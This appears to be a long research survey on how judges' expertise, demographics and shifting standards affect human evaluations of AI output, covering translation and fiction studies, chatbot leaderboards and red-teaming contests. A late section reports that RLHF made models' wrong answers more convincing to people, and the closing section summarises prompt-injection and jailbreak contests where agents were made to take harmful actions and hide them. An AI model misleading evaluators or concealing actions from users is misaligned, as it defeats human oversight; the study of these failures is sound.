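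Even professional translators can miss the difference between human and machine translation if they see too little text. In Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), translators compared a human and a machine translation and chose which better expressed the meaning of the Chinese original. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons of single sentences (46%) and 104 of 178 comparisons of whole articles (58%). In one article, Microsoft's system had translated the name of an app in three different ways, which nobody could notice from a single sentence. The experiment had no lay judges, so it is evidence that context matters, but it doesn't test the effect of expertise.

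### Crowdworkers and professionals on the same scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) did more to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the method. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated translations from a 2020 competition on the same scale from 0 to 6, and both groups could see the surrounding document. A second group of professionals marked individual errors, and a serious error usually counted five times as much as a minor one. The table shows how two human translations ranked among the competing versions.

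| Judges and method | Human translation, Chinese to English | Paraphrased human translation, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition ratings | 9th of 9 | 10th of 10 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 7th of 10 | 5th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
| Professionals, marking errors | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

In both professional ratings, only other human translations ranked higher. The competition had used crowdworkers for Chinese to English and both researchers and translators for English to German, and its method differed in several ways. The two middle rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same scale.

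Professionals also saw larger differences between the English-to-German versions. Their average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowdworkers' ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. Each sentence had three ratings from professionals and one from a crowdworker. The extra ratings would have made the professionals' averages more precise, but they would not explain the wider range.

Linguists produced the paraphrased translation by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. If so, the crowdworkers misjudged its accuracy rather than expressing a different but equally valid taste.

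This argument is partly circular because Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error marks as the standard for judging everyone else. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their scores for individual sentences were only moderately correlated (about 0.5). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports that people are unreliable at marking detailed translation errors. For some languages and subjects, LLMs agreed with the human annotators more than the humans agreed with each other. Professional marks are still better evidence than the crowd's scores, but they are not definitive.

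### Readers of translated novels

*Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared literary translators with writers and copy editors who judged only the English. Both groups strongly preferred human translations of literature to Google Translate's, partly because the machine translations were too literal.

The rating method can make students look less discerning than they are. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared four professional translators with four students, most of whom had studied linguistics. On a scale from 0 to 6, the professionals scored published human translations above those of the best systems 94.4% of the time, while the students did so about 42% of the time. But when the same students had to pick the best and worst of four or five versions, they put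 the human translation ahead about 82% of the time.

These percentages are rough because there were so few judges. The measure also assumes that the human translation is better, so it can't test whether the professionals were right.

Readers reject the output of newer systems much less readily. In a 2026 study, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues gave 15 avid readers English translations of the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Each reader compared the published human translations of two books with versions that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had produced together. After reading about 8,000 words of each version, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons. When they later compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words, they preferred it in 522 of 772.

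The preference was about equally strong in both results, at 63% and 68%, but only the second was statistically significant, mainly because the passages provided more data. Preferences also varied widely between books, with readers preferring the AI version in anywhere from 4% to 88% of a book's passages. Two readers of the same book preferred the same full excerpt for only six of the 15 books, so one person's overall preference was a poor guide to another's.

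### Trained writers and general readers

The largest of these comparisons in fiction gave experts and ordinary readers the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages.

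Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers judged pairs that did not include their own work. Another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, judged the same pairs, and the two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here, it divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt, then:

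odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

A value of 1 means no preference, and lower values favour the human writers. The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that AI won about 27% of comparisons, not about one in nine. The percentages below come from this formula, and for the fine-tuned model they match the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues published.

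| AI excerpts and readers | Writing quality: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Closeness of style: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, trained writers | 0.13 (27%) | 0.16 (29%) |
| Prompted models, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained writers | 1.87 (58%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, general readers | 5.42 (70%) | 16.65 (80%) |

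With prompted models, the trained writers agreed with each other on quality far more than the general readers did (κ = 0.41 versus 0.08). If chance agreement is 50%, this means two trained writers would make the same choice about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

The general readers agreed less because their individual tastes varied widely around a slight overall preference for AI. Guessing would very rarely produce a 57% preference across their roughly 2,850 judgments of quality, so they were unlikely to be choosing at random. The writers' higher agreement doesn't prove them right. They had trained in similar programmes, and their fellow writers wrote the human excerpts, so they may share a taste for that kind of prose.

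### What fine-tuning changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete works except for the passages that the writers had imitated. Both groups of readers then preferred the AI excerpts to the human ones, for quality as well as style. The gap between the groups on quality fell from about 30 percentage points to 12.

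The trained writers may have objected to recognisable habits in the prompted models' prose that fine-tuning removed. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like, but the general readers were not. Clichés statistically accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's ratings and the trained writers' choices.

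Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports an even larger change. Experts preferred the human writing for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, compared with 44.0% for lay judges, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. The design, the number of experts and the experts' agreement figures for prompted models all match the 2025 study, so this appears to be another analysis of the same expert judgments, not an independent replication.

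The percentages differ between the two papers partly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted majority votes, with separate panels of three experts and five lay judges for each pair. Voting magnifies a preference, just as it raised the accuracy of Russell and colleagues' panel. If each expert has a 73% chance of picking the human excerpt, a majority of three will pick it about 82% of the time.

Voting also leaves fewer data points. With 90 fine-tuned pairs, the 6.7-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so this analysis can't show that the groups had come to agree. The analysis of individual judgments, which had more lay readers, still found a significant difference after fine-tuning. The safer conclusion is that the gap shrank substantially but did not disappear.

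The effect of expertise therefore depends on the model that people are judging. A researcher who tested only prompted models would have concluded that experts and the public disagree about whether AI writes better than trained writers. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model would have found that both groups prefer AI and differ in how strongly. (The fine-tuned test also used fewer authors and only one of the three original models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change.)

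### What different readers value

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that experts and lay judges gave different reasons for their choices. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and described its emotional effect in general terms. Experts wrote longer explanations and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay judge objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants an easy read, but Wallace often wrote very long sentences, so it is a poor objection to the imitation.

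The two groups sometimes used the same standards. In an interview after the experiment, one of the trained writers worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen easier writing over something more distinctive.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to identify types of reader from readers' ratings alone. They combined five datasets containing a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher, then recorded which features the model relied on. When they sorted the readers into two groups by these features, one group was mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts.

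| Mostly lay readers | Mostly experts |
|---|---|
| Readability | Variety of topics |
| Sentence length and complexity | Sentence rhythm and rhetorical variety |
| Range of vocabulary | Emotional tone and how much it varies |

Marco and colleagues argue that these differences explain why earlier studies disagreed about AI fiction. Lay judges preferred AI stories 57.6% of the time in one dataset, while critics and professional writers preferred them only 2.2% of the time in another. However, the lay judges compared a small language model's stories with those of average writers, while the professionals compared early chatbots' stories with ones from *The New Yorker*. The stronger human writing could have produced much of the difference even if both groups had the same taste.

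The reader types may also partly reflect the datasets. Experts and lay readers read different stories, and a feature can help predict someone's ratings only if it varies among the stories that person read. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is stronger evidence that the readers themselves differ, because both groups judged the same pairs.

### When wrong answers are convincing

In programming, medicine and law, some errors are matters of fact, and a judge who misses one may reward a worse answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* how training can make this problem worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on human preferences. For one task, the reward was based on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models' answers.

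Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions about long passages or to programming problems were correct. The researchers knew the right answers to both. RLHF did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

This experiment compared models before and after training, so it doesn't show how much specialists would have reduced the errors. It also doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, because training that rewards approval can favour convincing mistakes if judges don't notice them.

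A difference in judges' knowledge alone can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose chatbot A makes a factual error in 30% of its medical answers and chatbot B in 10%. Lay judges and doctors both prefer A's writing style in 60% of comparisons, but judges who notice an error in only one of the answers choose the other. If errors are independent, lay judges who notice 20% of them would choose A 57% of the time, while doctors who notice 90% would choose A 48% of the time.

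To find out whether the doctors had noticed more errors or just disliked A's style, researchers would have to ask judges to mark the errors they see, then check the marks against reliable answers.

### Do experts notice more or want something else?

The best evidence that experts notice real flaws comes from translation. The original text limits what a correct translation can mean, and most of the serious errors that professionals marked for Freitag and colleagues were accuracy errors. Toral and colleagues cite earlier research on 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little of the text. The crowdworkers probably missed any mistranslations they left uncorrected.

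Differences in taste more plausibly explain disagreements about fiction. Judges have no original text to check against when deciding whether an ornate sentence is beautiful or overwritten, and someone who reads for pleasure may reasonably value clarity over an unusual voice. A publisher who wants to know what the public will enjoy should therefore give more weight to general readers, even if experts can explain their choices better.

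The trained writers judged without labels and switched to preferring AI after fine-tuning changed its prose, which suggests that they don't simply favour human authors. But their switch doesn't show whether the habits they disliked in the prompted excerpts were flaws. A better test would show general readers the faults that experts marked and ask them to choose again. If readers changed their minds, they had probably overlooked something they cared about, though some might just be deferring to the experts. If they kept their original choice, a difference in taste would be more likely.

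These studies provide much less evidence about familiarity with LLMs. The researchers who served as judges for Toral and colleagues worked on language technology, so they probably knew more about translation software than the professional translators did, but they were less able to distinguish its output from human translations. This weakly suggests that technical knowledge can't replace domain expertise, though the evidence comes from only three people and a system that predates modern chatbots.

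Familiarity with LLMs could also affect preferences by changing whether readers think AI wrote a text. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, readers thought the translation they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 comparisons, but they correctly identified the AI translation in only 17. They may have marked a version down because they suspected AI, or they may have assumed that the version they liked was human. The second explanation is plausible because the questionnaire asked for their preference before their final guess. If it is right, readers with more experience of LLMs might guess better without changing which translation they prefer.

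## Do leaderboard results depend on who votes and when?

Leaderboard results depend on both who votes and when. In one large study, the model that young Americans ranked first came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. The date of a vote seems to have more effect on how often people reject both answers than on which answer they prefer. Between 2023 and 2024, visitors to a popular leaderboard rejected both answers increasingly often, even when they were judging models that had not changed.

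### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. A Bradley–Terry model turns all the votes into ratings. If model A's rating is Δ points above model B's, A's expected score against B, counting a tie as half a win, is:

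expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but the leading models are much closer. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model, which gave it an expected score of 51% against that model. Against the model in 15th place, 34 points behind, its expected score was only 55%. When margins are this small, two groups of voters with modestly different tastes can rank different models first.

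Arena's voters are not a representative sample of the public. They decide for themselves whether to visit, what to ask and, after reading the answers, whether to vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the 1.26 million votes they studied. Even millions of votes can be a poor guide to the general public's preferences, though they may measure those of Arena's visitors very precisely.

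### Younger and older voters

Prolific, which supplied participants for several of the Turing tests, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE and recruits and pays its voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the leaderboard's results for 28 models, based on 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that leaderboards need carefully recruited voters.

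Participants chose their own topics, sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, and then picked the better model or declared a tie. Prolific recruited 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A statistical model estimated how far each group's preferences differed from the average and weighted the overall ranking to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. The researchers measured disagreement by comparing each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

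Some of this movement is noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared only about 130 to 190 times per group. That sample size alone would leave a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on a model's share of wins. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preference could move one of them several places. But noise should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so it doesn't easily explain why age groups differed about twice as much.

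The difference between age groups may come partly from the questions they asked. If younger people asked for different kinds of help, they could have preferred a different model even while judging answers by the same standards as older people.

Younger people probably use chatbots more, but the study can't support treating age as a measure of experience with AI because Prolific did not group participants by LLM familiarity. A 60-year-old who uses chatbots all day counted as the same kind of voter as one who has never tried them. Petrova and colleagues warn against tuning models on "narrow, tech-savvy feedback", but their results do not separate tech-savvy participants from others.

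The census weighting has the same limitation. It can correct for having too many young people in the sample, but not for the possibility that people who sign up for online studies use AI more than others their age.

Older participants also declared more ties. The tie rate for the overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, and the rate for task performance and reasoning rose from 32% to 39%. Older participants may have missed differences that younger people noticed, or thought them unimportant.

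### Rankings for experts and professions

Some leaderboards now publish separate expert rankings, but "expert" can describe the prompts rather than the voters. LMArena launched Arena Expert on 5 November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that an AI model classifies each prompt by whether it shows an expert's knowledge and reasoning. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. The method does not use voters' qualifications.

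One prompt that passed was a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and how it helps prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might write that, but so might a student who couldn't tell a correct proof from a flawed one. Arena (2026) nevertheless says in a user guide that the Expert ranking covers "prompts created by expert contributors".

The filter does separate models more clearly. The top 30 models span 84 rating points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 when the same number of votes is sampled at random from all prompts. The gap between two models can also change a lot. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, puts Claude Opus 4.5 five points behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts but 105 points ahead on expert ones. Its expected score against Grok therefore rises from about 49% to 65%.

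LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder questions could also produce them. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost nine. This would be expected if extra reasoning helped more on harder questions, even if the voters were no better at judging. Because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, Arena's votes can't separate the two explanations.

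Arena also uses an AI model to sort prompts by occupation. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking by seven points and the ranking for software and IT questions by one point (Arena, 2026).

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI, uses information about its voters. At its launch in September 2025, Scale AI criticised other evaluations for relying on "tech enthusiasts". But its own voters are not typical of the public. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 88.6% have a college degree and 58.2% are aged 18 to 34. They volunteer to vote and are not paid, but they get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). People who value that access probably use AI more than most, but the technical report describes voters by continent, education,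 age and language, not by experience with AI.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 108,176 votes across professions, using the most recent job title on each voter's résumé. Adding 209 terms for profession to a statistical model of the votes improved its fit by 393 on a standard scale, where chance alone would produce an improvement of about 209. With the topic of the prompt controlled for, the improvement was 305, so the excess over chance fell from 184 to 96. This suggests that topic accounts for roughly half of the apparent effect of profession.

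The rest is still statistically significant, but with this many votes, a test can detect differences too small to matter. The test also treats votes as independent even though some people voted several times, so it probably slightly overstates the certainty.

In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than people in other jobs did. But even within coding, the two groups may have asked for different things. Technology professionals wrote 50% of the questions about managing large-scale infrastructure, but only 30% of technology questions overall. To find out whether engineers judge code differently, Scale would need to show both groups the same answers, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with trained writers and general readers. That would test the effect of domain expertise, but not of familiarity with LLMs.

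### Harsher votes on unchanged models

People often complain that a chatbot has "got dumber". Sometimes the company has changed the model, but the complaint could also come from standard drift, a change over time in how good an output must be before judges accept it. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using Arena's public records from May 2023 to August 2024.

The analysis included only votes in which both models were frozen, meaning their versions did not change, which left 1,260,967 votes. Some of these models were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, that OpenAI offered as fixed, and others were models that their developers had released for anyone to download. Voters did not know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation could not directly affect the result.

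The analysis starts from a simple account of how people vote. Suppose a voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and will accept nothing below a threshold, r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

If a voter thinks two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10 and the threshold is 5, the voter picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better. Rejections can therefore become more common without any change in which answer people prefer. Closer reading would have the same effect, because a voter who notices more faults sees both answers as worse. Harder questions or a hidden change to the models would also make rejections more common.

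To measure the trend, the researchers compared each pair of models with itself over time:

probability of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months since May 2023

The term α_pair gives each pair of models its own starting level, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site can't produce a trend. β, the average monthly change in the rejection rate for the same two models, was 1.71 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. The average rejection rate was 17.1%.

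A simpler check gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all 14, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%, or about 1.5 percentage points a month.

The size of the rise over the whole period is less certain than its direction. Most votes (92%) are from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that was on the site for only about two months, so the long trend is pieced together from many short ones. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

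Voters' preferences between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points over 7.4 months, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that picked one answer) had no trend. The margin of error allows a change of up to two points either way. But the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models. Changes in individual pairs could also cancel out in the overall share.

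Drift in judges' standards can still affect ratings if "both are bad" votes count as half a win for each model, as in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of decisive votes. If the share of votes that are decisive falls from 65% to 50%, the stronger model's expected score falls from 61% to 58%, and its lead shrinks from about 76 rating points to 58. A reader could wrongly conclude that the weaker model was catching up.

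### Did the voters change?

Some of the rise could have come from harder questions. The public records contain no prompt or answer text, only labels for language, subject and several kinds of difficulty. Controlling for these and for conversation length reduced the trend only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy English questions with a single reply, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

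These controls explain only about 2% of the variation in votes, so they could have missed something important. Chen and colleagues calculate that, to remove the trend, all the prompt features, recorded and unrecorded, would together have to explain about 23% of the variation, assuming the unrecorded ones were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. That seems unlikely, but only a comparison of votes on identical prompts could settle the question.

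A company can also change how it runs a frozen model, for example by giving it different hidden instructions. The researchers looked for signs of this in answer lengths. Only eight of the 40 models they checked had stable lengths, but rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month for pairs of those eight. Changes to the website don't explain the trend either, since rejections still rose by at least 1.03 points a month within the periods between updates.

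The voters themselves are the most likely remaining explanation, and the records offer several ways to compare them.

| Comparison on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All voters | 1.71 |
| The same voter at different times | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

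A change in who votes can't fully explain the rise, because it also appears within the same voters over time. That estimate comes from 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. They made up 6% of voters but cast 29% of the votes. The figure for the same voter and the same pair comes from far fewer votes and has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

Newcomers' first votes suggest that later users also arrived with higher standards. Someone who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than someone who first voted on the same pair in May 2023. Neither group had recorded experience on Arena, so practice on the site can't easily explain the difference. The later newcomers may have become used to better AI elsewhere, but they may also have differed in other ways from the site's earliest visitors.

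People who had already voted at least ten times on the site were also more likely to reject both answers, by 2.56 points in the same month and on the same pairs. This compares different people, so those who kept voting may have been pickier from the start. Within the same voter, controlling for the number of earlier votes lowered the monthly rise in rejecting both answers from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so most of the rise was associated with the passing of time rather than practice at voting.

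Seeing a strong model once did not make people harsher on their next vote. Arena chose which models they saw, so this was close to a natural experiment. The result is consistent with people's standards changing slowly as they gain experience.

But the overall rise was uneven. Rejections jumped by about five points when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and by almost nine around 7 August, when traffic to the site also surged. Voters' standards are unlikely to change that much in a day, so an influx of different visitors more plausibly explains the August jump. Leaving out that final week lowers the main estimate to 1.56 points a month.

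All these comparisons depend on identifying voters by network address. A university or an office may appear as one voter, and someone who votes from home and work may appear as two. Some of the "newcomers" were probably earlier visitors using a new connection, so the results for this group are weaker evidence about people new to Arena than they appear.

Nobody recorded how much AI the voters used outside Arena. The average rating of models on the site rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The data also can't show whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely at the answers. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would expose people to stronger or weaker AI and then ask them to rate the same saved answers. Including answers with known faults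 would show whether people had become stricter or more observant.

The records also end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announces the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Those could help researchers compare similar prompts, but 14 weeks is a short time to measure a slow trend.

### Removing the drift

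If voters' standards rise for every model at once, researchers can use votes on other frozen models to estimate how much of a change to subtract. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in March and 22% in July. If rejections rose by six points over the same months on pairs without that model, the adjusted increase is one point.

Chen and colleagues tested this method, called re-anchoring, on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the adjustment, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone following each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the month-to-month changes using only pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted those changes from its own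 votes. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The test is convincing because each model's correction was calculated without the votes on that model. But the method removes any change that affects all the models, including harder prompts or a new page design, so its success shows that the models shared a trend, not that rising standards caused it.

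A leaderboard can use the method without knowing the cause, as long as it keeps showing old models to voters. Reusing saved pairs of prompts and answers would provide a stricter reference, because the questions would also stay the same.

Without such a reference, progress can go unnoticed. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023. The raw figures still help a company see whether its customers are satisfied today, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted figures.

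The same problem affects the human ratings that developers use to train models. A person might have rejected an answer in 2024 that a similar person called acceptable in 2023, so combining labels from both years mixes two standards.

### Expectations about a named model

Arena's voters can expect more of AI in general, but the site hides which model they are judging. When people know a model's name, they may also judge it against what they have heard about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 162 American Prolific workers that changed a model's description but not the model itself.

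Each participant used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a web page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. They rated its usefulness and intelligence before and after these tasks.

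Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After the tasks, the first group's ratings had fallen and the second group's had risen, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The people with inflated descriptions were using weaker models on average, because only a weaker model can be presented as a stronger one. This makes the remaining gap notable. However, the main results include no test of whether the gap after use was larger than chance would produce. The evidence that descriptions shape first impressions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect lasts after people use the model.

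The model's real capability affected the quality of the finished work, but the description had no detectable effect on it. Changes in people's ratings were much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations than to the quality of their work. Part of this contrast may come from noisy grading, which can hide a real relationship. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human graders, who agreed with each other no better.

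The influence of the description did not vary with how often participants used chatbots or how comfortable they felt with them. But with only 54 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between frequent and infrequent users.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim about blind leaderboards, because participants saw a model's name and rated it without comparing it to another. The experiment applies more directly to customer surveys and in-app ratings, where people know which product they are using.

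Voters may recognise a model from its style even when its name is hidden. People who use many models are presumably better at this, so a model's reputation could still affect how experienced voters choose. A leaderboard could measure recognition by asking some voters to guess the models' names before it reveals them.

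## How far does red-team success depend on who attacks and who grades?

Red-team success depends heavily on the attackers, whose skill determines which failures they find, and on the graders, whose knowledge determines which of those failures count. In public competitions, a small group produces most of the successes but also makes most of the attempts. The graders' effect is easier to isolate because researchers can give several graders the same answers. When they have done this, they have obtained very different success rates.

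### A few people make most of the attacks

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. The researchers also estimated how effective each worker was and found that some were particularly good at the task.

These differences didn't spoil the comparison between models. The researchers had assigned workers to models at random, and controlling for the most prolific and most effective workers did not significantly change the main results. But a different group of workers could have produced higher or lower success rates for every model.

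When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they also found successful types of attack that appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' data. This may be partly because most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which gave them an incentive to work fast. Some produced many similar attacks with little thought.

Newer competitions offer prizes for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The top 50 participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

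Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their influence is clear, but these figures are poor evidence that they were more skilled. If the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, about 3.2% of their attempts succeeded, the same rate as for everyone else. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other participants, because they made about 60 times as many attempts. They may still have been more skilled, since choosing harder targets would have lowered their success rate.

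There is better evidence that individual attackers matter. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. In four of the groups, every attack came from one person. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the contest might have missed this weakness.

Prize rules can also affect the number of successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with almost 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. Its $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes as well as speed and being first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes gives people a reason to repeat an attack that works, so the total partly reflects repetition.

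### Which kind of skill?

Red-team results rarely separate the effects of an attacker's familiarity with LLMs, skill in computer security, and knowledge of the attack's subject. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed the demographics of 115 of their workers, but they did so anonymously, so they couldn't link the answers to the attacks. They also didn't know what subject knowledge the workers had.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its safeguards. Applicants rated their experience of jailbreaking language models as new, hobbyist or full-time bug-bounty hunter (someone who earns money by reporting flaws). Most of those invited had jailbroken models before. Asking applicants about their experience is useful, but this scale mixes experience with how people earn a living, and it doesn't measure their knowledge of biology or chemistry.

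Contests often identify skilled attackers only by their results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 tasks that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. The players clearly differed, but these counts don't show whether the best ones knew more about language models or more about security.

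Personal experience can also make people effective attackers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people from stereotyped groups who tried to make a model behave harmfully in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous attempts as successes raises the rate to 80%. These rates aren't comparable with the 3.2% in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, because participants there had to make an AI agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user. The counts also don't show how much personal experience helped. Measuring that would require giving the same task to people without such experience.

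To find out which skill matters most, researchers would need to recruit security specialists, subject specialists and people with neither background, with heavy and light LLM users in each group. Everyone would attack the same system for the same number of hours.

### One system, three panels

Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of breaking a system in one attempt, and an expert has a 20% chance. If each attacker's chance is p and their results are independent, the chance that a panel of n people finds at least one failure is:

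chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

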